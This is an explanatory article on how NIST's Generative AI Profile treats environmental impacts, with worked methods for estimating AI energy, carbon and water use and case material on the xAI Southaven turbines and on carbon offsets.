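# Environmental impacts as a risk category in NIST's generative AI profile

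## What NIST's generative AI profile says about environmental impacts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities, and Map covers identifying what a system is for and whom or what it could affect. Measure covers testing and assessment. Manage covers the response, which can mean reducing a risk, accepting it or switching the system off. Each function has numbered subcategories, and Measure 2.12 is the one on environmental impact.

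In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. NIST posted a draft on April 29, 2024 and published the final text that July as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered NIST AI 600-1. NIST uses "profile" to mean the framework applied to one setting or technology.

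The Profile is voluntary, but lawyers told companies to take the draft seriously. In *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), the law firm Sheppard Mullin pointed to proposed state legislation that would give AI companies a legal defense if they had adopted a recognized risk framework. In *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that NIST guidance can set industry expectations and end up in contracts. What NIST included and left out can therefore matter even to companies that haven't chosen to adopt the Profile.

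### Twelve risks and the rule for choosing them

NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse: access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation, which is false output stated confidently; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenization; human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional attachment; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration, meaning parts from suppliers that an organization has not vetted or cannot trace. The list is alphabetical, so the fifth-place position of environmental impacts does not indicate their importance relative to the other risks.

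NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The Profile covers risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

Environmental impacts easily pass that test. A model uses electricity every time it runs, so the probability of some impact is close to one and nearly all the uncertainty is in the magnitude. The CBRN entry fits the test less well. Its description begins "In the future", and NIST cites research in which the language models of the time gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. NIST evidently did not apply the evidence rule strictly, but its definition of risk allows the entry, since a small probability of a very large harm can still be a serious risk.

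In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the twelve risks, drawn partly from a British-led scientific report on advanced AI. The groups are technical malfunction, human misuse, and ecosystem or societal risks. The third group includes environmental impacts, data privacy and intellectual property. "Ecosystem" here refers to effects that reach beyond a single system or organization, not to natural ecosystems. The label fits environmental impacts because the combined load of many companies' chatbots might noticeably change a regional power grid, though one company's chatbot does not. This is a practical difficulty for the Profile, which guides individual organizations that can each see only their own share of the impact.

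NIST had asked commenters on the draft how to group the risks. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, offered several schemes. One sorted risks by the main inputs to a model (data, algorithms and computing power), and the environmental risk was the only one listed under computing power.

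### The description of the risk

The final definition covers the effects of "high compute resource utilization in training or operating GAI models" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI) and related consequences that "may adversely impact ecosystems". The April draft, which Sheppard Mullin reproduced, used the phrase "high resource utilization in training GAI models" and referred to outcomes that "may result in damage to ecosystems".

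The main change from the draft wording is the addition of operation. A popular model may answer requests for months or years after its release, and the draft did not clearly cover any of the resources consumed in that time. The other edits narrow or soften the wording. "Resource" became "compute resource", which covers water or minerals less naturally, and a milder phrase replaced "damage".

Section 2.5 of the Profile expands on the definition in three short paragraphs. It says that training, maintaining and operating generative systems takes a lot of resources, with potentially large energy and environmental footprints. It also says that energy use and carbon emissions vary with the kind of content, the hardware, the task and the stage of the work. The stages are pre-training on a large body of data, fine-tuning for a narrower purpose, and inference, which is running the finished model to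 answer requests. These factors mainly affect energy use. Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity, which NIST did not list, because the same computation causes more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on a hydroelectric one.

The section's only number is NIST's estimate that training a single large language model built on the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco. NIST presents the estimate as current, but the link leads to a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, whose figure covered an automated search through many model designs rather than one ordinary training run.

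For inference, NIST relies on *Power Hungry Processing*, a 2023 study by Alexandra Luccioni and colleagues. They found that generative tasks, such as summarizing a text, used more energy and emitted more carbon than discriminative tasks, such as sorting texts into categories. NIST doesn't say how large the difference was. Still, a company that only needs to route customer emails to the right department has an environmental reason, as well as a financial one, to try a classifier before a chatbot.

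NIST also says that distillation and compression can reduce the energy a model uses per request. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. In compression, they shrink an existing model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Making and tuning the smaller model also takes computation, so the net energy savings depend on how much the model is used. Suppose, for illustration, that distillation consumes 10,000 kilowatt-hours and the smaller model saves one watt-hour per request. The organization would break even after ten million requests. A busy public service might reach that number quickly, but an internal tool for a small office might never reach it.

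The section ends by acknowledging that there is "no agreed upon method" for estimating the environmental impacts of generative AI. Later sources suggest that this has not changed much. In a 2025 report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, the head of the standardization bureau described current approaches as highly variable, full of data gaps and heavily reliant on estimation. ITU (2025) added that they often omit supply chains and hardware manufacturing. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of research on AI's environmental footprint, reports that researchers are still calling for formal disclosure of the environmental impacts of training and inference.

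Estimates of environmental impacts exist, and an organization can make its own, but two organizations may include different things and reach figures that can't be compared. This weakens the entry because NIST defines risk as probability combined with magnitude. Without a common way to establish magnitude, a manager has no firm basis for ranking environmental impacts against the other eleven risks.

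Section 2.5 mentions energy and carbon but omits water, which data centers use for cooling. For this risk, the Profile mentions water only as an example in one of its suggested actions.

### The four suggested actions

Most of the Profile consists of tables of suggested actions, 212 in all. Each action has an identifier that gives its function and subcategory, so MS-2.12-003 is the third action under Measure 2.12. Each also has tags for one or more of the twelve risks, and only four actions have the "Environmental" tag.

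| Action | What NIST suggests | Other risk tag |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.11-003 | Engage directly with communities that generative AI might affect, in order to identify the people, groups and ecosystems exposed to it | Harmful Bias and Homogenization |
| MS-2.12-002 | Record the expected environmental impacts of developing, maintaining and deploying a model when making product design decisions | None |
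| MS-2.12-003 | Measure or estimate impacts such as energy and water use for training, fine-tuning and deployment, and check the trade-off between resources spent in training and at inference | None |
| MS-2.12-004 | Check that carbon capture or offset programs work, and address concerns about greenwashing | None |

All four suggested actions belong to the Measure function. They consist of identifying, recording, estimating and checking, and none includes reducing energy or water use. The last is the closest to a remedy, but it concerns the quality of programs meant to compensate for emissions and whether the claims about them are greenwashing, which means making an activity look cleaner than it is.

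Measure 2.12 contains one more action, MS-2.12-001, on assessing "safety to physical environments" when deploying a system. NIST tagged it as Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, a category that otherwise covers the text and images that models generate. MP-1.1-002 covers assessing effects on the physical environment, among many other things, but NIST tagged it only for harmful bias. Readers who filter the Profile for environmental impacts will miss both actions.

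Murray and colleagues had complained about inconsistent tagging in the draft, and one action in the final version also has a tag, "Civil Rights violations", that matches none of the twelve risks. A count of tags is therefore a rough guide to NIST's coverage. Even with the two stray actions added, the environmental total would be only six.

The profile tags 31 actions for CBRN risks (13 under Govern, 4 under Map, 9 under Measure and 5 under Manage) and 18 for confabulation. Environmental is the rarest tag, and the second rarest, for obscene and abusive content, has 14 actions.

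The distribution of environmental tags matters more than their number, because decisions are covered in Govern and Manage. In GV-1.3-002, NIST asks organizations to set minimum thresholds that a system must meet before they approve its deployment. That action is tagged for CBRN, confabulation and dangerous content. GV-1.3-007, tagged for CBRN, information security and information integrity, calls for a plan to halt development or deployment when a system poses an unacceptable risk. No equivalent action has the environmental tag. The Profile sets out no threshold for energy, water or emissions, no plan to halt a system on environmental grounds, and no response to poor measurements. NIST's suggested factors for sorting systems into risk tiers also omit environmental harm, though they include users' emotional entanglement with chatbots.

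Measure 2.12 calls for assessing environmental impacts "as identified in the MAP function", but no Map action in the profile carries the environmental impacts tag. The parent framework does refer to impacts on "the planet" in its first Map subcategory.

The Profile also offers little help to organizations that buy access to a model. Most organizations pay for access to a large model rather than train one, and the supplier holds the energy data. The Profile lists ten actions under Govern 6.1, the subcategory on third parties, covering contracts, supplier assessment and due diligence. These actions name intellectual property, privacy and security, but none involves asking a supplier how much energy or water its model uses.

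### Why the coverage is thin, and what the older guidance adds

NIST explains the unevenness by saying that it drew on a public working group and limited the group's focus to four themes: governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST writes that the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations" and that later revisions may add subcategories, risks and actions.

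The profile's focus on four themes explains much of why it has only four environmental actions. Provenance accounts for the many actions on watermarks and deepfakes, and pre-deployment testing suits CBRN risks, which evaluators can probe by questioning a model. Energy use does not fit naturally under either theme. The explanation is weaker for governance and incident disclosure, which left room for more environmental actions. Requiring a product team to estimate energy use before launch is ordinary governance, and the definition of an AI incident that NIST quotes in its appendix includes harm to the environment.

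The final Profile has roughly half as many possible actions as the April draft, which covered the same number of risks but listed more than 400 actions by Hogan Lovells' count. Murray and colleagues had argued that the list needed priorities, because even the actions in subcategories that NIST marked as "foundational" numbered several hundred.

Older guidance fills part of the gap. NIST's Playbook for the AI RMF gives advice on each subcategory, and myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.12* reproduces the environmental entry. The entry covers more than section 2.5 does. Besides energy, water and greenhouse gases, it includes raw material mining, hardware transport and electronic waste. It also describes rebound effects, in which efficiency gains lead people to use a service more, cancelling some or all of the saving.

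The Playbook's suggestions are also more demanding. Organizations should choose indicators for energy, water or emissions, establish a measurable baseline, weigh a system's performance against its sustainability, and estimate its lifetime emissions with a carbon calculator or similar tool. They should also decide what levels of consumption and emissions are acceptable and what they will do if those levels are exceeded. The Profile includes neither step, although the Playbook still leaves each organization to set its own limits. Another question in the entry is whether a deployed system could cause pollution, toxic spills, fires or explosions, which is probably the kind of danger MS-2.12-001 is meant to address.

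The Profile itself contributes the trade-off between training and inference, the check on offsets, and direct engagement with communities about ecosystems. It was meant to be used with the AI RMF and the Playbook, and NIST states at the head of the action tables that the activities in both already apply to generative AI. But the tables do not repeat the Playbook's advice on acceptable levels, so an organization that builds its checklist from the tables alone will have no rule for deciding when the energy use it measures is too high.

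## Measuring the energy, carbon and water used by a model

In the first half of MS-2.12-003, NIST asks organizations to measure or estimate the energy and water they use to train, fine-tune and deploy a model. NIST supplies no formula, but researchers have used much the same one since 2019, and it is simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. Published figures differ mostly because researchers and companies include different machines and different hours of work in their calculations.

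### Drawing the boundary

A training figure usually covers only the final run, the one that produced the released model. Developers also run failed attempts, small trials and searches for good settings. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of one of their earlier projects. A single training run took 120 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The whole project took 239,942 GPU hours, about 2,000 times as many.

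The ratio is surely smaller for the largest models, because nobody can afford thousands of month-long runs. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, describe one project where exploratory work took about as much computation as the final training, which would still double the total. In July 2026, *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use* still described final training runs as the typical focus of environmental assessments.

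Fine-tuning a model usually takes less energy than the original training. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), the inference study that NIST cites, estimated that fine-tuning one open model, BLOOMz-7B, used 7,571 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about 15 percent of the 51,686 kWh used in its original training. But many people may fine-tune the same open model, and *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) points out that these versions usually go untracked even where the developer reports the original training. A company that adapts someone else's model should count all of its own fine-tuning and state whether it has included any share of the original training.

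Once a model is in service, its operator keeps spare machines switched on for surges in traffic. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that idle machines accounted for 10 percent of the energy used for a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot. That share would probably be much higher for a small internal tool, because its machines may sit idle for most of the day.

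Embodied impacts are the emissions, water and materials that go into making chips, servers and buildings. Chip makers disclose little about them. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that embodied emissions make up as much as half of the total carbon footprint of models on Meta's computers. In Google's figures, hardware manufacturing and direct emissions together make up about 30 percent of the total. The embodied share rises as the electricity gets cleaner.

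Each of these items adds to the total, so an organization that counts carefully can look worse than a competitor that counts only its chips. A figure is hard to interpret without a statement of what it includes.

### The calculation

The energy used for computing equals the number of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) multiplied by the average power each one draws and the hours they run. The power figure should include each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server. A meter on the server's power supply captures this, while a reading from the chip alone leaves out the main processor, memory and fans. An organization without meters can use an online calculator, with some loss of accuracy. Patterson and colleagues compared two calculators with their own emissions figures for the same models, and the calculators' results ranged from about half to nearly two and a half times those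 figures.

The remaining steps are multiplications:

- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Multiplying by it adds cooling and power losses.
- Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kWh of electricity.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters used on site, mostly for cooling, per kWh of computing energy.
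- Power stations use water too, so a full count also multiplies total energy by the liters consumed per kWh generated.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer trains a model for 720 hours (30 days) on 1,000 accelerators that each draw 1 kilowatt.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 1,000 × 1 kW × 720 hours | 720 megawatt-hours (MWh) |
| Total energy | 720 MWh × PUE of 1.2 | 864 MWh |
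| Emissions | 864,000 kWh × 0.4 kg per kWh | about 346 tonnes of CO2 |
| On-site water | 720,000 kWh × 1 liter per kWh | 720,000 liters |
| Water for generating the electricity | 864,000 kWh × 2 liters per kWh | about 1.73 million liters |

Real inputs vary enough to change the estimate substantially. At a PUE of 1.59, which Patterson and colleagues give as the 2020 average for US data centers, the same training run would emit 458 tonnes. Location can matter more. The carbon intensity of the electricity used for the Google models they examined ranged from 0.201 kg per kWh in North Carolina to 0.545 kg in Taiwan, which would give the example emissions of 174 to 471 tonnes. A company that subtracts its clean energy purchases could report a much lower figure.

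Power stations use about 70 percent of the water in the example, and a company that reports only WUE would omit that share. Cooling with air instead of evaporating water lowers the on-site figure but usually uses more electricity. A total in liters also doesn't show whether the water came from a wet region or a dry one.

Patterson and colleagues used this method to estimate the energy and carbon footprint of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their inputs were 10,000 GPUs drawing 330 watts each for 14.8 days, a PUE of 1.10 and the US average carbon intensity of 0.429 kg per kWh. The result was about 1,287 MWh of electricity and 552 tonnes of emissions.

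The simplest way to estimate inference energy is to multiply the energy per answer by the number of answers. Suppose the invented model uses 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) per answer, including cooling, and gives 10 million answers a day. It would use 3 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, and its total inference energy would equal its training energy after 288 days. At 10,000 answers a day, this would take almost 800 years.

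### Where the 300 flights came from

NIST's comparison with 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York comes from the tables of Strubell and colleagues, which have two entries for a translation model named Transformer (big). Training the model once, on eight GPUs for 84 hours, emits 192 pounds of CO2, about a tenth of the 1,984 pounds they assign to one passenger's return flight. Training it with neural architecture search, an automated search through many designs, emits 626,155 pounds, equal to 316 return flights for one passenger, and this is the entry behind NIST's figure.

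NIST also left out that the flight emissions are per passenger. According to Patterson and colleagues, a full jet emits about 180 tonnes on the same return trip, so 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) is less than two full jets would emit.

The estimate for the search was too high. Google researchers had run the search, and Strubell and colleagues based their estimate on the number of training steps in Google's paper. They assumed the search had trained full-size models, but Google had used a smaller stand-in task. Patterson and colleagues found the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organization. For Google's own chips and data center, they put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes instead of 284, a factor of 88. Patterson and most of his co-authors worked at Google, which had an interest in a lower number but also had the records of what it had run.

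This correction was three years old when the Profile came out. In January 2024, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, had also traced the 300 flights to an architecture search. *Sustainability Trade-Offs of Generative AI*, a post from the US standards institute ANSI, still gives the figure as the carbon emissions from training "certain AI models".

The figure of 284 tonnes was too high for ordinary training of most large models of its time. Patterson and colleagues calculated training emissions for five language models from 2019 and 2020. Four came to between 5 and 96 tonnes, and GPT-3 came to 552. The largest models have since grown far beyond GPT-3. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the month NIST published the Profile, and put its training emissions at 8,930 tonnes before counting clean energy purchases, about 31 times NIST's figure. The 300-flight comparison therefore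 still overstates the emissions from training a small model, but greatly understates those from training a large one.

### Energy per request

Luccioni and colleagues measured 88 models on ten tasks, using a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. They ran 1,000 queries from each of three datasets per task and repeated each set ten times. Classifying a text used 0.002 Wh per query on average, summarizing one used 0.049 Wh and generating an image used 2.9 Wh. Summarization therefore used about 25 times as much energy as classification, a gap that NIST mentions without giving a number.

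The kind of model mattered as well as the task. A small classifier built to detect sentiment emitted 0.32 grams of CO2 per 1,000 queries, compared with 4.67 grams for the general-purpose BLOOMz-7B. The small classifier would probably still emit less today, but the absolute figures are out of date. The text generation test produced only ten new tokens (words or pieces of words) per query, while a chatbot's answer often runs to hundreds. The researchers also ran queries one at a time, which uses more energy per query than processing many together, as commercial services do.

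How an operator runs a model can affect energy use more than which model it picks. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 0.12 Wh of GPU energy per request in a basic setup, but roughly a hundredth of that (0.0011 Wh) with lower-precision numbers, specialized serving software and evenly spaced requests. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that two popular techniques for speeding up responses do not necessarily cut energy use in proportion.

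Three companies published figures for their own chatbots in 2025. Elsworth and colleagues measured Google's chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure for ChatGPT in a blog post. The French company Mistral AI studied its Mistral Large 2 model in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025).

| Company and unit | Energy | Carbon | Water | What it counts |
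|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL | Servers, idle machines and cooling; manufacturing in the carbon figure only |
| OpenAI, average query | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.3 mL | Not stated |
| Mistral, 400-token answer | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL | Computing and manufacturing |

Google's estimate is the most detailed. Of the 0.24 Wh, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the rest of the server 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data center overhead 0.02 Wh each. Elsworth and colleagues got a lower figure, 0.10 Wh, when they counted only the chips in Google's most efficient data centers, as a benchmark might. Neither figure includes training, outside networks or the user's device.

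Several choices keep Google's numbers low. Its carbon figure uses 94 grams per kWh, after credit for clean energy purchases. The average for the grids it drew on was 345 grams, which would raise emissions per prompt from 0.03 grams to about 0.09. Its water figure covers only the data centers. At the hypothetical 2 liters per kWh from the example above, generating the electricity would add about 0.48 mL, almost twice the published amount.

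The median is also poorly suited to estimating total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and used the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They preferred this to a mean because a few heavy prompts distort the mean. But an organization adding up its own use needs the mean, because multiplying the median by the number of prompts misses much of the electricity those heavy prompts use.

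Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is about 170 times Google's. Mistral's wider accounting probably explains much of the gap in water. Mistral Large 2 is also big, with 123 billion parameters according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, while Google serves many prompts with smaller models distilled from larger ones. Mistral's study had more outside scrutiny than Google's. The consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency worked on it, and two other consultancies reviewed it, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted. Even so, Mistral considers the study only a rough estimate, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*.

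Independent estimates give some support to the energy figures from Google and OpenAI. Elsworth and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI, which calculated about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt in 2025, a tenth of a widely quoted 2023 estimate. They also show that two benchmarks of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave results equivalent to about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. One likely reason for the difference is that some benchmarks process requests one at a time and others in batches.

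None of these figures is safe to apply to a product in late 2026. Google reported that its median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, so short answers may now use much less than 0.24 Wh. Software agents that work through long tasks can use far more. Yet in October 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures from Google, OpenAI and Epoch AI for the energy used by an ordinary chatbot answer.

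The University of Utah's *Environmental Considerations of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that providers rarely have to publish newer figures, so outsiders have to infer them. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* does this by matching closed models to open models with similar observed performance. The group has tested the open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 runs. The dashboard gives separate estimates for chat and for agents, and includes idle capacity, cooling and construction, but not yet water. Its default settings assume electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams per kWh, almost seven times Google's factor. Unless a user changes that setting, differences between the dashboard's carbon estimates and Google's will mostly reflect their different assumptions about electricity.

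### Standards and reporting rules

There is still no agreed method for measuring a whole model, but ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, have defined some of the metrics, including power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). Their Software Carbon Intensity standard, ISO/IEC 21031 (2024), multiplies energy by carbon intensity, adds embodied emissions and divides by a unit such as a user or a request. The organization chooses the unit and decides what to include, so two companies can follow the standard and still publish figures that can't be compared.

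AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, gives models star ratings based on the GPU energy they use on set tasks, all run on the same type of chip. The ratings help a buyer choose between two open models, but they're a poor guide to how much energy a busy service would use because the benchmark runs requests one at a time.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, and regulators can consider energy use when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, according to The Decoder. But the Act accepts estimates. Providers must give the documentation to regulators on request, but are not required to give it to customers or the public.

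Several US proposals have called for NIST to help measure AI's environmental impacts. *Develop Energy Transparency Standards for AI Models* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, urged NIST to work with the Department of Energy on a recommended practice for both training and inference, possibly including common tests and hardware. Three days later, Senator Ed Markey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, under which NIST would have convened experts on measurement and set up voluntary reporting. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The Federation of American Scientists has similarly proposed that Congress direct the Department of Energy and NIST to collect uniform data on AI's energy footprint.

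NIST has drafted a standard on documenting datasets and models, under a project it announced in March 2025. Such a standard could give developers a regular place to report energy and water use. They would still need a separate measurement standard to specify what to include in the measurement, the test conditions, and whether to report the mean or the median.

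## Recording design choices, consulting affected communities and checking carbon offsets

In MS-2.12-002, NIST asks organizations to document expected environmental impacts when they make product design decisions. To use this record when choosing a model, a team has to write it beforehand from estimates and check them against measurements later.

### Design records

NIST gives no template. A page is enough for most products, and a reviewer can check much of it without technical training.

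| Entry | What to write down | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system must do and the lowest acceptable test score | "Best available model", with no score |
| Alternatives | Results for a smaller model and a non-generative one on the same test | The team tested only one model |
| Model | Size, or the supplier's name and version if the size is secret | No version number |
| Hardware and site | Chip type, data center region, local grid and water supply | A global average in place of a region |
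| Expected use | Answers per day and their usual length, with high and low forecasts | Energy per answer only |
| Follow-up | Who will compare the forecast with actual use, and when | No name or date |

The alternatives entry probably has the most influence on the result. *Everyone must understand the environmental costs of AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the gap Luccioni and colleagues measured between small and general-purpose models was about thirtyfold for finding answers in a supplied text, even wider than for detecting sentiment.

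The record should also include hardware and site, because *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), a benchmark of the energy use, water use and carbon emissions of chatbot answers, identified infrastructure as a crucial factor in the results. For teams that fine-tune open models, *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* proposes standard carbon and water data for every release, with public dashboards that add up the figures across all versions of a model.

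A team can easily write the record afterwards to justify a model it already wanted. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the record's date with the date of the supplier contract or the first training run, and by asking for the rejected models' test results.

### When a smaller model saves energy

The second half of MS-2.12-003 concerns the trade-off between resources used in training and in use. The invented model from the previous section used 0.3 Wh per answer and gave 10 million answers a day. Suppose its developer uses 60 MWh to distill it into a smaller model that needs only 0.1 Wh per answer. Each answer saves 0.2 Wh, so the savings equal the energy used for distillation after 300 million answers, or 30 days.

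The 30-day estimate leaves out the rebound effects that NIST's Playbook describes. Economists express rebound as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving × 100%

The expected saving here is 2 MWh a day.

| Answers per day after the change | Energy per day | Actual saving per day | Rebound | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
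| 10 million | 1 MWh | 2 MWh | 0% | 30 days |
| 20 million | 2 MWh | 1 MWh | 50% | 60 days |
| 30 million | 3 MWh | None | 100% | Never |
| 40 million | 4 MWh | −1 MWh | 150% | Never |

These percentages are correct only if the smaller model caused all of the growth in use. If use would have tripled anyway, the old model would have needed 9 MWh a day, and the smaller one saves 6 MWh. A reviewer therefore needs the team's original forecast of use, which is another reason to put it in the design record.

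The same problem makes rebound hard to measure across the industry. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that data center workloads grew by 340 percent from 2015 to 2022, while energy use grew by only 20 to 70 percent, excluding cryptocurrency mining. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73 percent. Google's electricity use rose 37 percent in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's data centers became more efficient but its AI infrastructure grew even faster. Neither set of figures shows how much growth there would have been without the efficiency gains.

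Economists use models to estimate that missing comparison. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which every sector became 5 percent more energy efficient. The rebound was 30 percent in the short run and 50 percent in the long run, so efficiency still reduced energy use. Demand for AI may respond more strongly than demand for heating or transport. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that cheaper computation has consistently led to larger models and heavier use, and that rebound could keep total energy use roughly constant. That seems plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

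Energy use can also rise without new users if a model writes more text per answer, as reasoning models do when they write out long intermediate steps. If the distilled model wrote three times as much text per answer, it would use roughly 0.3 Wh again, erasing the saving. A reviewer should therefore ask not just for energy per answer but for total energy before and after the change, along with the number and average length of answers.

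### Affected communities: the Southaven gas turbines

In MS-2.11-003, NIST asks organizations to identify the people and ecosystems that a system could affect by engaging directly with communities. A dispute over the power supply for one of xAI's data centers involves several harms that a carbon or energy total would not include.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, develops the Grok chatbot. Its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, gets electricity from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act. In its complaint, the NAACP alleges that the companies installed and began running 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the turbines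 could generate at least 495 megawatts and, according to the NAACP, emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases are a main cause of smog.

The NAACP and its lawyers point out that some families live within half a mile of the turbines and that the Memphis area already fails national smog standards. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, released a study that estimated the health damage from fine particles at tens of millions of dollars, according to its timeline *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Other residents object to the noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a proposed class action over home values and quality of life.

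xAI's defense is that it relied on the state. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The federal government also took xAI's side. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. The project has economic weight too: Reuters (2026) puts xAI's investment at more than $20 billion and notes that Mississippi's governor fully backs it. In the noise case, the companies argue that several claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

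On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. According to Stan, she accepted that the regulator had told xAI of its position, but held that this did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". The ruling does not settle what penalties or pollution controls, if any, xAI will face.

xAI applied for a permit for 41 turbines in January 2026, and hundreds of residents attended a hearing in February, according to SELC. If the complaint is right, 27 turbines were already running by then, which makes it hard to count the hearing as community engagement. The state granted the permit, and the NAACP (2026) and two other groups appealed in April.

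A good engagement record gives dates and lists whom the company met, what they objected to, what the company changed and why it rejected the other requests. A reviewer should be suspicious if the first meeting took place after construction began, if only officials and business groups attended, or if nothing in the design changed. Residents need to have their say while the company can still move the site, add pollution controls or wait for a grid connection, though engagement doesn't require the company to accept every demand.

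### What a company that rents a model can ask

A company that pays for access to someone else's model has little influence over any of this. It didn't choose the site, may not know which data center handles its requests, and may account for only a tiny share of the load. Consulting the data center's neighbors would therefore achieve very little.

It can still put questions to its supplier:

- Which regions handle our requests, and can we choose among them?
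- What is the mean energy and water use per request for our kind of work?
- Do any of those sites generate their own power, and do they have the required air permits?
- What have local residents objected to, and how did the operator respond?

In MG-3.1-005, NIST suggests that organizations review the documentation for third-party models. NIST did not tag that action as environmental, but a purchasing team can add these questions to the same review. Many suppliers won't have answers. TechTarget's *Generative AI's environmental impact explained* cites a finding from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that most commercial developers do not disclose their training emissions. Many data centers also run generative AI alongside other work, which makes its share hard to separate. If a supplier refuses to answer, the buyer should record the refusal and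 use its own estimate, with a wide range, because a blank entry or a zero would be misleading. The buyer has the most influence through its choice of supplier and the number of requests it sends.

### Carbon offsets

A carbon offset is a payment for emissions avoided or removed elsewhere, which the buyer counts against its own emissions. In MS-2.12-004, NIST asks organizations to verify that offset programs work. An offset must be additional, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the payment. It must also be permanent, because a protected forest that burns down ten years later releases its carbon. Only one party can claim each tonne, which is double counted if a company and the country hosting the project both subtract it from their totals.

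Additionality is the hardest to check because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects that sold credits for preventing deforestation. Thirty-six of the projects reduced deforestation, but the 44 together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). At that ratio, a developer that bought 346 credits to cover the 346 tonnes from the example training run would have offset about 32 tonnes.

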